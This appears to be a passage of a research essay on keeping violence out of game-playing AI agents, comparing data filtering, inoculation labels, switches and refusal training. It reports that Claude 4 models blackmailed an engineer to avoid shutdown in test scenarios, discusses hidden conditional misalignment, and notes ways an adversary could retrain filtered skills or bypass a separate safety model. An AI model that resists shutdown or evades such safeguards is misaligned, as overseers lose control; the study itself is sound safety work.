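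Rathi and Radford measured how much new medical text a model needed to catch up completely with an unfiltered one. They compared filtering with unlearning, in which developers train a finished model to lose a subject. At 1.8 billion parameters, the model trained with phrases blanked out needed 13 times as much text as the unlearned model, while the model trained with whole documents removed needed only 1.5 times as much. O'Brien and colleagues found a much larger advantage for removing documents, although the two teams removed different subjects, compared filtering with different safeguards and measured recovery differently. Larger models also needed less new text to catch up, relative to the computing power spent on their original training. Chen and colleagues did not test further training and list it as future work.

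Data for teaching violence to a game-playing agent is much less scarce than the data needed to undo a biology filter. Magne and colleagues have published their collection of game recordings, which includes the players' inputs and plenty of combat. Anyone who had the weights of a peaceful agent could use these recordings to teach it combat without paying players to make new ones. Google DeepMind has kept control of who uses its SIMA agents, so for now this is mainly a problem for projects that publish their agents' weights.

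An excluded skill could also return unintentionally. O'Brien and colleagues tested something close to this by training their models further on ordinary encyclopedia articles. Circuit breaking quickly stopped working, while the filtered models knew no more about dangerous biology than before. This is one of the best results for the view because it distinguishes removing an ability from hiding it. By analogy, a game agent that had never learned to fight should be able to keep training in peaceful games without picking up the skill.

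An agent could still learn to fight by practising in games that include combat. The SIMA 2 agent practised in ASKA, a game about building a Viking village that was left out of its original training. At first it succeeded at fewer than a quarter of a fixed set of tasks. After several rounds of practice scored by a Gemini model, it passed the success threshold on all of them, without training on any human recordings of the game. The sample tasks the team lists are peaceful, such as gathering berries and putting out a campfire. But ASKA also has combat, and a model that generates practice tasks could easily include some. Moonshot removed cyberattacks from its practice tasks as well as its text, and a developer who wants an agent without fighting skills would likewise need to keep fighting out of the practice tasks.

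Defenders of exclusion can accept most of this and still argue that making violence harder to train back in is worthwhile. Few users will retrain a model, and retraining takes data, equipment and some expertise. Rathi and Radford suggest offering the filtered version of a model to the public and a complete one to trusted users. They estimate that a developer could train the missing material back in fairly efficiently, while an adversary would still find it expensive.

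They also expect filtering to help somewhat even if very large models can pick up a forbidden subject from a handful of examples. A model that has to work out what it was never taught must reason at length, which gives monitoring systems more text to examine. This would help with an agent that writes out its reasoning before acting, as the SIMA 2 agent can, but not with one that goes straight from the picture to the key press.

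Leaving violence out of training need not interfere with other safeguards either. Rathi and Radford trained their finished models to refuse medical questions and answer ordinary ones. The model trained with only medical phrases removed refused medical questions twice as often as the unfiltered model, with no notable rise in refusals of ordinary ones. The model trained with whole documents removed refused ordinary questions almost as often as medical ones. If game agents behave the same way, a developer who leaves out whole games may find it harder to teach the agent which orders to refuse than one who cuts only the fights.

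## The case that exclusion only hides violence, because attacking and using objects share the same movements

Critics of exclusion think an agent can learn to attack even if its developer deletes every violent example, because peaceful play teaches the same movements. On this view, a filtered agent looks harmless only because nothing has yet prompted it to use those movements on a living target.

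### One button for chopping and hitting

Minecraft shows this overlap. MineRL is a toolkit that lets programs play the game, and its *General Information* describes a tree-chopping exercise in which the agent starts in a forest with an iron axe and earns a point for each log until it has 64. The agent can walk, jump, sneak, sprint, turn its head and "attack", and only "attack" cuts wood. The exercise doesn't require hitting any animals, but an agent that masters it will have pressed the attack button repeatedly.

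MineRL's newer list of actions is longer but still has no separate action for breaking blocks. The toolkit's "use" action, which its *Environment Handlers* defines as the right mouse button, opens doors and gates and operates whatever the player is holding. So in Minecraft, attacking shares a button with chopping and digging, but not with opening a door.

MineDojo's *Action Space*, the guide to a set of Minecraft tasks that the SIMA team later used for testing, lists both "attack" and "destroy". "Destroy" only empties a slot in the player's inventory, so the two actions do not separate violence from the ordinary use of objects.

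Human players run into the same limit. In *Separate attack/destroy*, a Minecraft Education support thread, someone working with a student who plays entirely by eye tracking asks for a way to put attack and destroy on different keys. The person who answers doesn't know of one.

Breaking a block and attacking a creature differ in timing. According to the Minecraft Wiki, players hold the button down to break a block and click it once to hit a creature. An agent that had only chopped trees might hold the button when it should click. This would make it fight clumsily but wouldn't prevent its first hit.

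In menus, the "attack" button also picks up items and puts them down, as Baker and colleagues explain, so a count of "attack" presses is a poor measure of violence. The scripted agent in MineRL's *Hello World*, a beginner's tutorial, only has to run to a target, but it holds down "attack" at every step, along with the keys for moving forward and jumping. The button presumably helps it clear obstacles.

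In other games the overlap can be wider. Abi Raad and colleagues note that most games use the left mouse button to grab or interact with objects, which helps explain why their agents could grab an object the instruction identified by colour in a game they had not trained in. In games where the left button also attacks, an agent that has learned to press it on whatever the instruction names would be able to strike a simple blow.

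### What a filter changes and what it leaves

The argument becomes more precise if one splits the policy into a choice of subgoal and a way of carrying it out:

p(press | image, instruction) = Σ_g p(press | image, g) × p(g | image, instruction)

The sum runs over every subgoal g that the agent might be pursuing at that moment, such as chopping the tree or hitting the pig. The first factor is the probability that an agent with subgoal g presses the button. The second is the probability that it has that subgoal, given the picture and the instruction. The formula assumes that the wording of the instruction affects the agent's movements only through its choice of subgoal. This can be a useful description of the network's behaviour even if the network doesn't contain a list of subgoals.

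Here is an example with invented numbers. A pig and a tree are both within reach. An agent trying to hit the pig has a 0.9 probability of pressing the left button while the pig is in the centre of the screen. An agent trying to chop the tree has a 0.02 probability of doing so by accident. The developer then deletes the text of every order to attack but keeps the recordings. The agent no longer connects the word "attack" with anything in particular, so the probability that "attack the pig" makes it try to hit the pig falls from 0.95 to 0.10.

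| Instruction | Chance that the agent tries to hit the pig, before and after filtering | Chance that it presses the button on the pig, before and after filtering |
|---|---|---|
| "attack the pig" | 0.95, then 0.10 | 0.856, then 0.108 |
| "bring back meat" | 0.80, then 0.80 | 0.724, then 0.724 |
| "gather wood" | 0.05, then 0.05 | 0.064, then 0.064 |

The first entry in the last column, for example, is 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.02 × 0.05 = 0.856. The filter works well against the order it targets. But it does not change the 0.9, so an order to bring back meat, which contains no violent word, still leads the agent to hit the pig almost three times in four.

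The developer could also filter out requests for meat, but would then have to foresee every other wording. This is especially hard with an agent built on a pretrained language model. The *SIMA 2* agent was trained to act using only English, yet *SIMA 2* reports that it follows instructions in French, German, Mandarin and even emojis, because it inherits Gemini's grasp of language. Deleting the word "attack" from the game recordings might barely lower the second factor in such an agent, since it already knows the word.

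Leaving out whole games is a stronger measure because it also removes the recorded blows. If no recorded player ever hit a pig, the agent has no direct examples from which to learn the first factor for that subgoal. If that factor falls from 0.9 to zero, an agent told to "bring back meat" presses on the pig only 0.4% of the time, always by accident. But if the agent can apply what it learned from trees and rocks to pigs, the factor might fall only to 0.6, and the agent would still press on the pig 48% of the time. We can't determine from the algebra alone which of these is closer to the truth.

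The claim about filtering instructions follows from how the training works, as long as the recordings stay in the training data, while the claim about selecting games depends on how far agents generalise.

### Fighting in games the agents had not trained in

Neither SIMA agent trained in Minecraft, so their results there give some idea of how far fighting carries over to an unfamiliar game. The SIMA 2 team tested both agents on 50 types of MineDojo task, which covered combat, harvesting and working up to better tools. Each type had 15 starting configurations.

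The first agent's only two successes, harvesting dirt and fighting a spider, both involve pressing the left button on something close by, as the critics would predict. But the first agent failed at harvesting logs, another of the 50 types, which uses the same button. A player has to hold the button down on one log for about three seconds. Dirt is almost everywhere, and a spider may come to the player, so an agent could perhaps manage both with very little aim. The team suspects that the first agent did badly because Minecraft looks more abstract than its training games and because the tasks require Minecraft-specific knowledge.

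The second agent completed 26 types of task, including harvesting coal, cobblestone and logs as well as fighting zombies and skeletons. This count doesn't measure how reliably it completed them. The tasks were hard for newcomers. The team recruited people who had played other video games but never Minecraft and gave them written instructions on the controls, and these people succeeded in about 19% of their first attempts at 16 of the tasks. The team warns against comparing people and agents too directly, because people more often ran out of time, whereas agents explored badly.

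Both agents had trained on the fights in Valheim, so none of this shows that peaceful play teaches fighting. The SIMA 2 team points out that Minecraft resembles the training games in requiring players to gather resources, build things and fight enemies. Only the appearance of the enemies and the world was new to the agents.

The tests do show that skills spread across games. Abi Raad and colleagues found the same thing on a larger scale when they compared their main agent with agents each trained on a single environment. The main agent did better in all seven environments tested, by 67% on average. Training on each game can therefore improve the agent's play in the others, and this probably applies to fighting as much as to any other skill.

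Magne and colleagues measured separately how well combat skills transfer to a new game. They trained NitroGen on its whole collection except for one 3D action role-playing game, then trained it further on 30 hours of that game. They compared it with an identical network trained from scratch on the same 30 hours with the same amount of computing. Pretraining improved success by a relative 52% on combat tasks, 25% on navigation and 5% on tasks specific to that game. If the network trained from scratch had won a hypothetical 40% of its fights, the pretrained one would have won about 61%.

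Much of fighting is evidently common to many games, but a shared button can't fully explain this, because controls differ from game to game and, as the team notes, players' custom settings can change what the same input means. The shared skills probably include recognising an enemy, keeping the right distance and dodging in time. An agent would learn most of these from fights, and NitroGen's training data, which leans towards action games, had plenty of them.

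Results from a second game in the same study also suggest that what is in the training data matters. The game was an isometric roguelike, which the player sees from above at an angle. Averaged over different amounts of new data, pretraining improved success by 10% in this game, compared with 25% in the 3D one. Magne and colleagues think this is because the training data contained more games like the 3D one. If transfer depends on training on similar games, then leaving out games with a lot of fighting should reduce how much combat skill carries over, as defenders of exclusion hope.

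The 52% figure may also be imprecise. In the team's main tests, the model attempted three tasks per game, five times each. If the transfer test was similar in size, the combat result comes from a small number of fights.

The NitroGen experiment did not include a third network pretrained only on games without fighting. Training one on the same 30 hours would show how much of the 52% gain remained. If most of it did, ordinary play would teach much of what combat requires, as critics of exclusion believe, whereas if almost none did, the skill would have come from the fights. An outside team with enough computing power could attempt this with the published data, though deciding which games count as peaceful would be harder.

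Baker and colleagues further trained their Minecraft agent, which had learned from ordinary survival play, on about 420 hours of people building simple houses from dirt, wood and sand. Afterwards it made 59 times as many wooden planks. It also hunted animals and raided villages more often, which at first looks like hidden violence coming back, since building a house requires neither.

This evidence is weaker than it seems. The agent had already hunted before the extra training, so it had not returned to violence after being peaceful. The paid builders may also have hunted in their recordings, since the team doesn't describe removing such play. Raiding a village could mean taking its supplies without hurting anyone. The team also doesn't report how often the agent did either. The safest conclusion is that further training for a peaceful purpose doesn't necessarily make an agent more peaceful.

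### Known verbs and new objects

Selecting games fails in the way critics expect only if an agent can combine things it learned separately. It might learn to hit things from chopping trees, and to recognise pigs from following or feeding them. To obey "hit the pig", it must then combine the verb and the object even though that pair never occurred in training. Researchers call this systematic generalisation.

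Hill and colleagues studied systematic generalization before agents had large pretrained models to draw on. In *Environmental drivers of systematicity and generalization in a situated agent* (2019), they suggest that their agent, in learning to follow its training instructions, also learned something general about how word-like symbols combine and how the combination should affect its actions. They stress that it fell well short of an adult human's systematic thought and behaviour.

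Hill and colleagues also suggest that strong generalisation may emerge in rich environments rather than in simple, abstract ones, though even their most realistic environment was much simpler than the real world. Developers now choose commercial games partly because they are rich. If Hill and colleagues are right, that richness also makes an agent more likely to work out an action that the developer left out.

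Vision-language-action models, which start from a pretrained model of text and images, have made new combinations easier. The SIMA 2 team says that agents trained from scratch largely failed outside their training settings, while these models can generalise to new objects and scenes. The team's agent played the opening of The Gunk, an adventure game it had not trained on. The player clears away a harmful substance with a handheld suction device, a tool unlike any in the training games. The agent noticed the words "ABSORB" and "HOLD" on the screen and worked out that it should hold down the left mouse button.

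In that case the agent already knew the movement but was using it with a new tool on a new target. An agent that can do this could presumably also use a familiar movement to follow an on-screen prompt to attack, even if it had never attacked anything before. SIMA 2 had trained on combat, though, and the team presents The Gunk as a demonstration, not as a measurement of how often such combinations succeed.

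In another of the team's demonstrations, the agent chose for itself what action to take. A user drew a tree and asked the agent to find an object of that kind and interact with it appropriately. The agent found a tree and chopped it down. Given a drawing of a pig, it would presumably do whatever it had learned that players do with pigs, which might be feeding them if the training games were mostly about farming, or slaughtering them if they were survival games.

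Habits of this kind could also help exclusion work. In robot experiments, Lian and colleagues showed that a model can do well in familiar scenes without any instructions. An agent that has only seen players walk past pigs may likewise ignore the verb in "hit the pig" and keep walking.

A direct test would train an agent to hit trees, rocks and crates, and to follow and feed animals, but never to hit an animal. The researchers would then order it to hit a pig. They would also order a harmless new combination, such as following a rolling crate, because an agent that fails at both is bad at new combinations in general. If it follows the crate but doesn't hit the pig, the failure has a more specific cause. The SIMA and NitroGen teams report no test like this.

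### The reply that a movement is not a tendency

Defenders of exclusion can accept that peaceful play teaches most of the movements used in attacking, but they reply that being able to make a movement is different from tending to use it violently. A carpenter who can swing a hammer could also hit a person with it, but nobody would say that learning carpentry had made the carpenter secretly violent.

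In the formula, the first factor describes capability and the second describes disposition. An agent may be very good at hitting pigs and still rarely try. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the agent in the earlier example tries to hit the pig 1% of the time when given a blank instruction, and otherwise chops the tree. It then presses the button on the pig about 2.9% of the time, and more than two thirds of those presses are accidents.

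Leaving out violent games does not prevent accidental hits, which happen because the same button controls both violent and harmless actions. MineRL's scripted runner holds down "attack" all the way to its target, so it could hit an animal that wandered into its path without having any tendency to hunt. Better aim would help, as would a penalty for hitting the wrong thing.

The hammer reply is a good defence of title selection, because leaving out fights also changes the agent's habits, but it is a poor defence of instruction filtering. Filtering leaves those habits in place, so critics are right to say that it only hides them.

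Even for title selection, the comparison with a carpenter is limited, because a carpenter can refuse an order to hit someone, whereas developers train an agent like SIMA to pursue whatever subgoal the instruction names. An agent that attacks because a user told it to hasn't revealed a hidden tendency in the sense used here, but the harm to the victim is the same. A training set without fights can leave an agent with little inclination to start one, but it contains no examples of an agent refusing an order to fight.

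## The case for showing the agent violence and teaching it when force is acceptable

An agent trained without any examples of fighting has no chance to learn when not to fight. It has no reason to treat "hit the villager" differently from "hit the rock", and it can't decline an order that it doesn't recognise as harmful. Several teams that train language models have made a similar argument about harmful text. In games, their approach would mean keeping the violent recordings, labelling them, and training the agent to tell acceptable force, such as driving off a wolf, from unacceptable force, such as killing a farmer for his tools.

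The SIMA, NitroGen, Game-TARS and Lumine reports don't describe trying this, so most of the evidence comes from language models.

### Bad data that makes a model easier to correct

In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained versions of Olmo-1B, a small language model, on a fixed amount of clean web text plus varying amounts of text from 4chan, an anonymous forum with a lot of abuse. The 4chan share ranged from 0% to 25% in steps of five percentage points. An automatic rater scored the models' output for toxicity from 0 to 100.

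Without any correction, the 4chan text made the models more toxic. But it also made them better at detecting toxic text and made their own toxicity easier to reduce. The team did this mainly by activation steering, which finds the direction in a network's internal activity associated with toxic text and pushes the activity in the opposite direction as the model generates text.

The table compares the clean model with the one trained on 10% 4chan text. ToxiGen and Real Toxicity Prompts are two sets of test prompts. The last column gives the model's average penalty on ordinary web text, calculated as in behavioural cloning. A higher number means steering has damaged the model more.

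| Steering | ToxiGen, clean / 10% 4chan | Real Toxicity Prompts, clean / 10% 4chan | Penalty on ordinary text, clean / 10% 4chan |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 / 49.5 | 31.2 / 46.1 | 2.60 / 2.62 |
| Weak | 36.3 / 16.3 | 24.8 / 20.1 | 2.63 / 2.65 |
| Medium | 28.3 / 8.2 | 20.4 / 14.3 | 2.72 / 2.85 |
| Strong | 19.8 / 2.6 | 13.3 / 7.1 | 2.88 / 3.23 |

At equal strength, steering reduces toxicity far more in the 4chan model than in the clean one, but it also does more damage. Comparing rows with similar damage is fairer. Medium steering of the 4chan model does about as much damage as strong steering of the clean one (2.85 against 2.88). The 4chan model is then much less toxic on ToxiGen (8.2 against 19.8) but slightly more toxic on Real Toxicity Prompts (14.3 against 13.3), so there is a large benefit on only one of the two tests.

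Li and colleagues explain the benefit geometrically. A network has to represent more concepts than its internal activity has dimensions, so the directions for different concepts overlap. They define the entanglement of concept i as

E_i = max over j ≠ i of |v_i · v_j|

where each v is the direction of one concept, scaled to length one. A value of 0 means that the concept is at right angles to all the others, and 1 means that it lies along the same line as another. When they trained a toy network with too little data on some features, those features were more entangled than the rest, and adding data brought the entanglement down.

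Training on labelled fights could help an agent separate attacking from chopping, which share movements. Suppose that in an agent trained without fights, the direction for hitting an animal has an overlap of 0.9 with the direction for chopping a tree. Pushing the agent's activity 10 units away from hitting animals would then also push it 9 units away from chopping trees. If training on labelled fights reduced the overlap to 0.3, the side effect would be only 3 units. These figures are invented, and nobody has measured the overlap in a game agent.

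Keeping the bad data only helps if the developer follows up with a correction. A developer who keeps the fights but skips that step would probably just get a more violent agent. In a separate test with prompts built to force harmful answers, the attacks succeeded 82% of the time against the unsteered model trained with 4chan text and 80% against the clean one. Strong steering cut those rates to 38.5% and 46%, respectively. The 4chan text barely helped when the correction was ordinary fine-tuning on good answers, but it helped a good deal when the correction was training on pairs of better and worse answers.

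The amount also matters. Toxicity after steering was lowest when 4chan made up 10% of the training text, and it rose again beyond that. The best share of fighting in a game collection may be quite different, but many collections probably already contain well over 10%.

### Removing harmful text compared with teaching about it

Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) made a more direct comparison in *Safety Pretraining*. They scored web text for harmfulness from 0 to 5 and trained 1.7-billion-parameter models on different versions of it. They then gave all the models instruction training that included examples of refusing harmful requests. Finally, they trained the models on school maths problems, because harmless training of this kind tends to weaken a model's refusals. They measured how often harmful requests succeeded.

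| Training text | Harmful requests that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Everything, unfiltered | 38.8% |
| Only text with a harm score of 0 | 43.8% |
| Also mildly harmful text, rewritten to explain its risks | 33.6% |
| Also dialogues in which an assistant refuses and says why | 25.1% |
| Also articles with moral lessons | 20.0% |

Filtering alone therefore made the model slightly easier to misuse. Maini and colleagues think this is because the model had never seen unsafe patterns and hadn't learned how to respond to them. The rise is only five points at a single model size, and keeping only the most harmless text is a much cruder filter than leaving out a few games. The result also doesn't contradict the biology filtering described earlier, because this test measured what a model would go along with rather than what it knew.

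*Alignment Pretraining* (2026) similarly supports adding good examples. It describes mixing synthetic documents into the ordinary training text, with only a slight effect on general ability and no obvious need to filter that text.

The comparison with games is imperfect because text can describe a killing without recommending it, while a recording of play gives the agent an act to copy. A rewritten account of a lynching can teach a model that lynching is wrong, but a policy that copies a player killing a villager learns to kill villagers, however the instruction is worded. The closest equivalent to the rewritten text would be new recordings in which a player meets the same villager and behaves differently.

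Maini and colleagues also tried keeping the harmful passages and scattering a special marker through them, at 5% of the positions in each passage and nowhere else. When the finished model writes, a search procedure compares several possible continuations and discards the half it estimates are most likely to be followed by the marker. With this added, the success rate fell to about 8%. Introducing the marker only in later fine-tuning left the rate at about 30%. This suggests that a developer should label the fights from the start of training.

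### Asking for the behaviour one doesn't want

Two teams working at the same time found a simpler kind of label, which they call inoculation prompting. During training, the developer adds an instruction that asks for the unwanted behaviour. The developer leaves the instruction out when people use the model, and the behaviour mostly disappears.

Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, showed this with GPT-4.1. They trained it on maths answers written entirely in Spanish and in capital letters. Normally the model would pick up both habits. When they put "You always speak in Spanish" in front of every training example, the model learned to write in capitals but answered in English.

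Their second experiment looks more like a collection of game recordings, where only some stretches are fights. Half the answers were in Spanish and half in French, and the team added the instruction only to the Spanish half. The resulting model reliably answered in French.

Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in a separate paper also called *Inoculation Prompting*, tested the method on nastiness, among other things. They trained a model on 24,000 replies from an online debating forum, chosen for being both persuasive and toxic, and added requests such as "Write a very mean and disrespectful response". Four of their five wordings reduced harassment in the finished model by more than the comparison method, which only adds a safety instruction at the time of use. Those four also made the model slightly more persuasive. In a game, the equivalent would be an agent that kept its skill at hunting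 but lost the habit of hitting every passing animal.

The prompt has to name the bad behaviour. Tan and colleagues found that a prompt very similar to a successful one had no effect when it didn't mention the behaviour. Wichers and colleagues found that prompts which brought out more of the bad behaviour before training generally gave better protection. Small changes in wording can matter a lot. "Behave as if the above solution is correct" worked much better against flattery than the same sentence beginning with "Respond". A model that already refuses harmful requests may also ignore the prompt. In *Inoculation Adapters* (2026), some prompts failed to bring out the bad behaviour, possibly for this reason, and telling the model to play a villainous adviser worked better.

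### What a label on a fight would look like

For example, a recording labeled with the instruction "gather wood" might show a player killing a passing boar on the way to a tree. Inoculation would change the instruction to "gather wood, and kill any animal you see" and leave the images and key presses unchanged. After training, a user would type only "gather wood".

Tan and colleagues suggest that inoculation works by making the bad example less surprising, which reduces the pressure on the model to change in general. This would apply to the boar in behavioural cloning, where the penalty is minus the logarithm of the probability that the policy gives the demonstrated action. Suppose a partly trained policy gives the blow a probability of 0.05 under "gather wood" and 0.6 under the longer instruction. The longer instruction then lowers the penalty from 3.0 to 0.51. The push that training gives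 to the action's raw score is one minus the probability, so it falls from 0.95 to 0.40. The longer instruction also explains the blow, so the network can tie the blow to that explanation instead of to gathering wood.

The method only suppresses what the label marks. To teach when force is acceptable, a developer would need to treat some spans differently from others.

| What the player does | Instruction during training | Intended effect |
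|---|---|---|
| Kills a boar on the way to a tree | "gather wood, and kill any animal you see" | The agent leaves boars alone when gathering wood |
| Fights off a wolf that is attacking | "defend yourself against the wolf" | The agent can still fight in self-defence |
| Stands back after an order to hit a villager | "hit the villager" | The agent declines |

Spans of the third kind hardly exist in ordinary recordings, because paid players do what they are told. The SIMA 2 team's pairs of "setters" and "solvers" would be a natural way to make some, with the setter giving a harmful order and the solver declining it. Someone also has to decide which fights count as justified, and many are unclear. For example, a player who walks into a wolf's den and fights the wolf has defended himself, but he also provoked the fight.

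Suppose the data contains 100 encounters with a boar under the instruction "gather wood", and the player attacks in 60 of them. A policy that copies them faithfully will attack 60% of the time. If the developer labels the 60 attacks, only the 40 peaceful encounters still carry the plain instruction, so the policy should learn not to attack under it. Deleting the 60 attacks would leave the same 40 examples, so perfect labelling is no better than perfect filtering at preventing attacks under the plain instruction. Labelling does keep the skill available for cases where the developer wants it, and it gives the network examples of the difference between attacking a boar and leaving it alone. But the agent also learns how to kill boars, and the right instruction is enough to make it do so.

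Labels also complicate classifier-free guidance, which requires some training with the instruction left blank. If the developer blanks out a random 10% of instructions, labels included, the policy will on average train on six attacks and four peaceful encounters with no text. It will then still attack 60% of the time when the instruction is blank. To prevent this, the developer would have to leave the labelled fights out of this part of the training.

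### Moral judgement in text games

An early attempt to give an agent moral guidance while leaving violence available used text adventures, in which a player reads a description and types what to do. *What Would Jiminy Cricket Do?* (2021) presents 25 such games and annotates the morality of players' actions. Immoral actions stay available, and the agent has to avoid them. The team used language models with some ethical understanding to steer an existing game-playing agent away from immoral actions, and reports that this did not reduce the agent's performance.

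The result shows that an agent can play well in a world full of bad options without taking them. But actions in a text game are already in words, so a language model can judge "kill the shopkeeper" before the agent does it. To judge a left mouse click, the model would have to look at the screen and work out what the click will hit, and a game agent makes several such decisions every second.

If the agent plans in words before acting, as SIMA 2 can, a language model could reject a plan to kill a villager. This check would still not catch an attack the agent never planned, such as a swing at an animal in its way.

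### Teaching the reasons as well as the behaviour

The best evidence on how to teach the distinction comes from Anthropic. Its Claude 4 models sometimes misbehaved when a fictional scenario gave them a strong goal and an unethical way to reach it, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) compared ways of training this behavior out of Claude Sonnet 4.

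Researchers first trained the assistant on about 10,000 examples very similar to the test, all showing it resisting the temptation to misbehave. The rate of misbehaviour fell only from 22% to 15%. Training on examples in which the assistant also reasoned about its values lowered the rate to about 3%, and more data of this kind lowered it to about 1%.

In another set of training conversations, the user faces an ethical dilemma and the assistant gives careful advice. Three million tokens of these conversations improved the test result as much as 85 million tokens of test-like examples. The model trained on the advice also had the best overall score for misbehaviour on a separate automated audit. Training on test-like examples improved the test result without reducing misbehaviour on separate audits, which Kutasov and colleagues consider risky because it makes the remaining problems harder to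 find.

The quality of the advice mattered a lot. In the last step of preparing the data, Claude rewrote each answer to fit Anthropic's constitution, which describes how Claude should behave. Without that step, the rate of misbehaviour was 19% rather than 1%.

The Anthropic results suggest that training a game agent on recordings of players who walk away from villagers they could have hit might help less than one would hope, and mainly in scenes like those recorded. Adding the reason for walking away might help more, at least in an agent that produces written reasoning. Fiction is another option. Documents about the constitution, combined with stories about AIs that behave well, reduced Claude's rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%, even though the stories weren't about blackmail.

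However, all of this took place in text. Claude misbehaved by writing messages and calling software tools, so the advice and the behaviour it changed took much the same form. It is an open question whether good advice about hunting would change what a policy does with the mouse. Kutasov and colleagues also found that misbehaviour was significantly more common when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. This could be a problem in games, where an agent nearly always plays a character.

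### How Google tests robots for declining unsafe commands

Robot developers can't avoid teaching some form of refusal, because a robot that works near people will sooner or later get a dangerous instruction. *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* explains that robot safety research until recently dealt mostly with avoiding collisions and reducing hazards close to the robot. Now that language and vision models control robots, safety also depends on how a robot interprets instructions and which ones it follows. The paper, by researchers at Google DeepMind and Princeton, introduces the ASIMOV benchmark to test this kind of safety.

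*Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) describes a newer version of the benchmark, called ASIMOV-Agentic. Google's July 2026 system uses a reasoning model, Gemini Robotics ER 2, to plan tasks and talk to people, and a vision-language-action model to move the robot. ASIMOV-Agentic tests whether the reasoning model refuses unsafe tool calls (requests to carry out an action), can predict if a task is possible, and asks a person for help when it is unsure.

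Google's *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* reports that the model stopped a humanoid robot when a person was nearby and let it resume only once the area was clear. The model did better than its predecessor and other leading models at following safety instructions and noticing people. In its model card, Google DeepMind (2026) reports that the model complies with the company's rules on harmful content about as well as Gemini 3.5 Flash. In November, the company released a successor, which Parada (2026), in *Gemini Robotics 2.5*, presents as safer, more dexterous and more reliable.

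The abilities that Google lists come close to what the third view requires, since the model has to recognise an unsafe action and decline it, but they don't include judging when force is justified. Stopping is nearly always the safe choice for a robot that tidies shelves, whereas an agent in a survival game will lose if it stops whenever force comes up, such as when a wolf attacks.

Google's design also weakens the argument for training the agent on fights. One model checks whether an action is safe and a second carries it out. The first model needs to recognise violence, but it could learn this from text and pictures, while the second trains only on peaceful play. The agent could then refuse violent instructions without having learned to fight. This wouldn't suit a developer who wants an agent that can defend itself, and it offers no protection if a user can run the second model without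 the first.

### Teaching that holds only in some contexts

A common objection is that an agent may learn to behave well only in situations that resemble its training. The studies of inoculation give this some support. Tan and colleagues found that ordinary prompts could bring the suppressed behaviour back fairly easily, even without asking for it directly.

*Conditional misalignment* (2026) explains why. A model can fit bad training examples by changing its behaviour everywhere, or only in contexts that share some feature with the examples. Inoculation reduces the general change but can leave the contextual one in place. When it does, the tendency is hidden rather than removed, and an ordinary test will miss it unless the test happens to include that feature.

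The cue may trigger misbehaviour even when the prompt negates it. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) tested a label made from an invented token instead of an ordinary phrase. Prompts containing the token raised the rate of misbehaviour, and prompts that negated it often did too. If labels on fights worked the same way, an agent trained on "kill any animal you see" might become more likely to attack after the instruction "don't kill any animals", which careful users would be the most likely to give.

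The problem varies a lot in size, so it doesn't rule out labels. *Conditional misalignment* reports that inoculation reduced broad misbehaviour by 75% to 90% in Anthropic's production training. *Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026) reports that a refinement called stratified inoculation leaked less of the unwanted behaviour than the standard method in all 36 comparisons with prompts that did not ask for that behaviour, and clearly less in 33. Wichers and colleagues found that inoculated models were more willing to misbehave on request in only two of the six cases they tested. The model they had trained on nasty forum replies was less nasty when told to be mean.

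### Policies without language

NitroGen takes no text, so a developer cannot attach an instruction to the fights in its training data. Inoculation also requires a model that already understands the instruction, and a policy that maps images directly to controller actions does not.

A developer could add a switch to the network instead. Writing z for the switch, the policy becomes

p(action | image, z)

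with z = 1 during recorded fights and z = 0 otherwise. The developer would then keep z at 0 whenever the agent is in use. Finding the fights would take a classifier, perhaps like the one the Lumine team trained to sort play by activity. Unlike words, a switch can't be set off by a clumsy or negated instruction. But it has no meaning when training starts, so at first it explains nothing, and the network has to discover what it stands for.

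Whether the network learns to use the switch depends on the scenes. If players sometimes attack boars and sometimes walk past them, the network needs the switch to predict which they will do. If every recorded player fights the same boss, the network can predict the fight from the picture alone. With z at 0, the agent would then have no peaceful example of that scene to follow, and it might well fight anyway. Lian and colleagues found the same weakness in robots. To fix it, a developer would need recordings of players who meet the boss and run away, or who never pick the fight.

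Even a well-trained switch would not protect against someone who had the agent's weights, because they could set z to 1.

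## Does the idea of violence come from the games or from the pretrained model?

Many newer game-playing agents start from a model already trained on text about hunting and war, and probably about the games themselves. Filters, labels and switches for game recordings are based on the assumption that an agent first encounters violence in the recordings. That is true of an agent that learns everything from play, but not of these newer agents.

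To attack, an agent needs both an idea and a movement. It has to know that "attack the boar" means hurting the boar, and perhaps that a dead boar leaves meat. It also has to aim and click at the right moment. In the earlier formula, the idea is part of choosing a subgoal, and the movement is part of carrying it out. If the agent learns both from games, leaving out violent games can keep it from learning either. If the idea comes from pretraining, the choice of games affects only the agent's movements and habits.

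### Where the two SIMA agents got their words

Because the first SIMA agent learned language from scratch, the numbers representing each word in its network started out random, and training adjusted them only when the word appeared in an example. A word that appeared in no instruction would have meant no more to the agent than a string of random letters.

A vocabulary learned this way is also finite, so a developer could list every word in the annotations, remove "attack", "kill", "hunt" and any others for violence, and know that none were left. Orders such as "bring back meat" would still get through, but they could contain only words on the developer's list.

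Abi Raad and colleagues did give the agent some outside knowledge through two pretrained vision components, one trained to match details of images with text and the other to predict video. These may have helped the agent tell a boar from a bush before it had trained on any gameplay. When the team replaced them with a vision network trained from scratch, the agent did worse overall, and the difference was statistically clear in four of the seven environments. But the part of the agent that read instructions was not pretrained.

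SIMA 2 starts from Gemini Flash-Lite, a smaller model in Google's Gemini family. *SIMA 2* reports that the team mixed the gameplay data with some of the kind of data Gemini was originally trained on, and that this was crucial for preserving the model's image understanding, reasoning and dialogue. After training, the agent scored 8.4% lower than the original model on a coding test, 15.4% lower in mathematics and 19.5% lower in science, in relative terms. Since the agent kept most of the original model's performance on these tests, it very likely also kept the meaning of "attack".

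The agent can also follow instructions in other languages and in emojis, which shows that it can connect a word or symbol with the right movement without having seen the two together. But the recordings did contain English words for the same kinds of action, so the agent was learning new names for actions it had practised. That is easier than performing an action that the developer had removed under every name. The emojis are slightly better evidence because the agent had to work out from an axe and a tree that the user wanted it to chop the tree down, although it had practised chopping.

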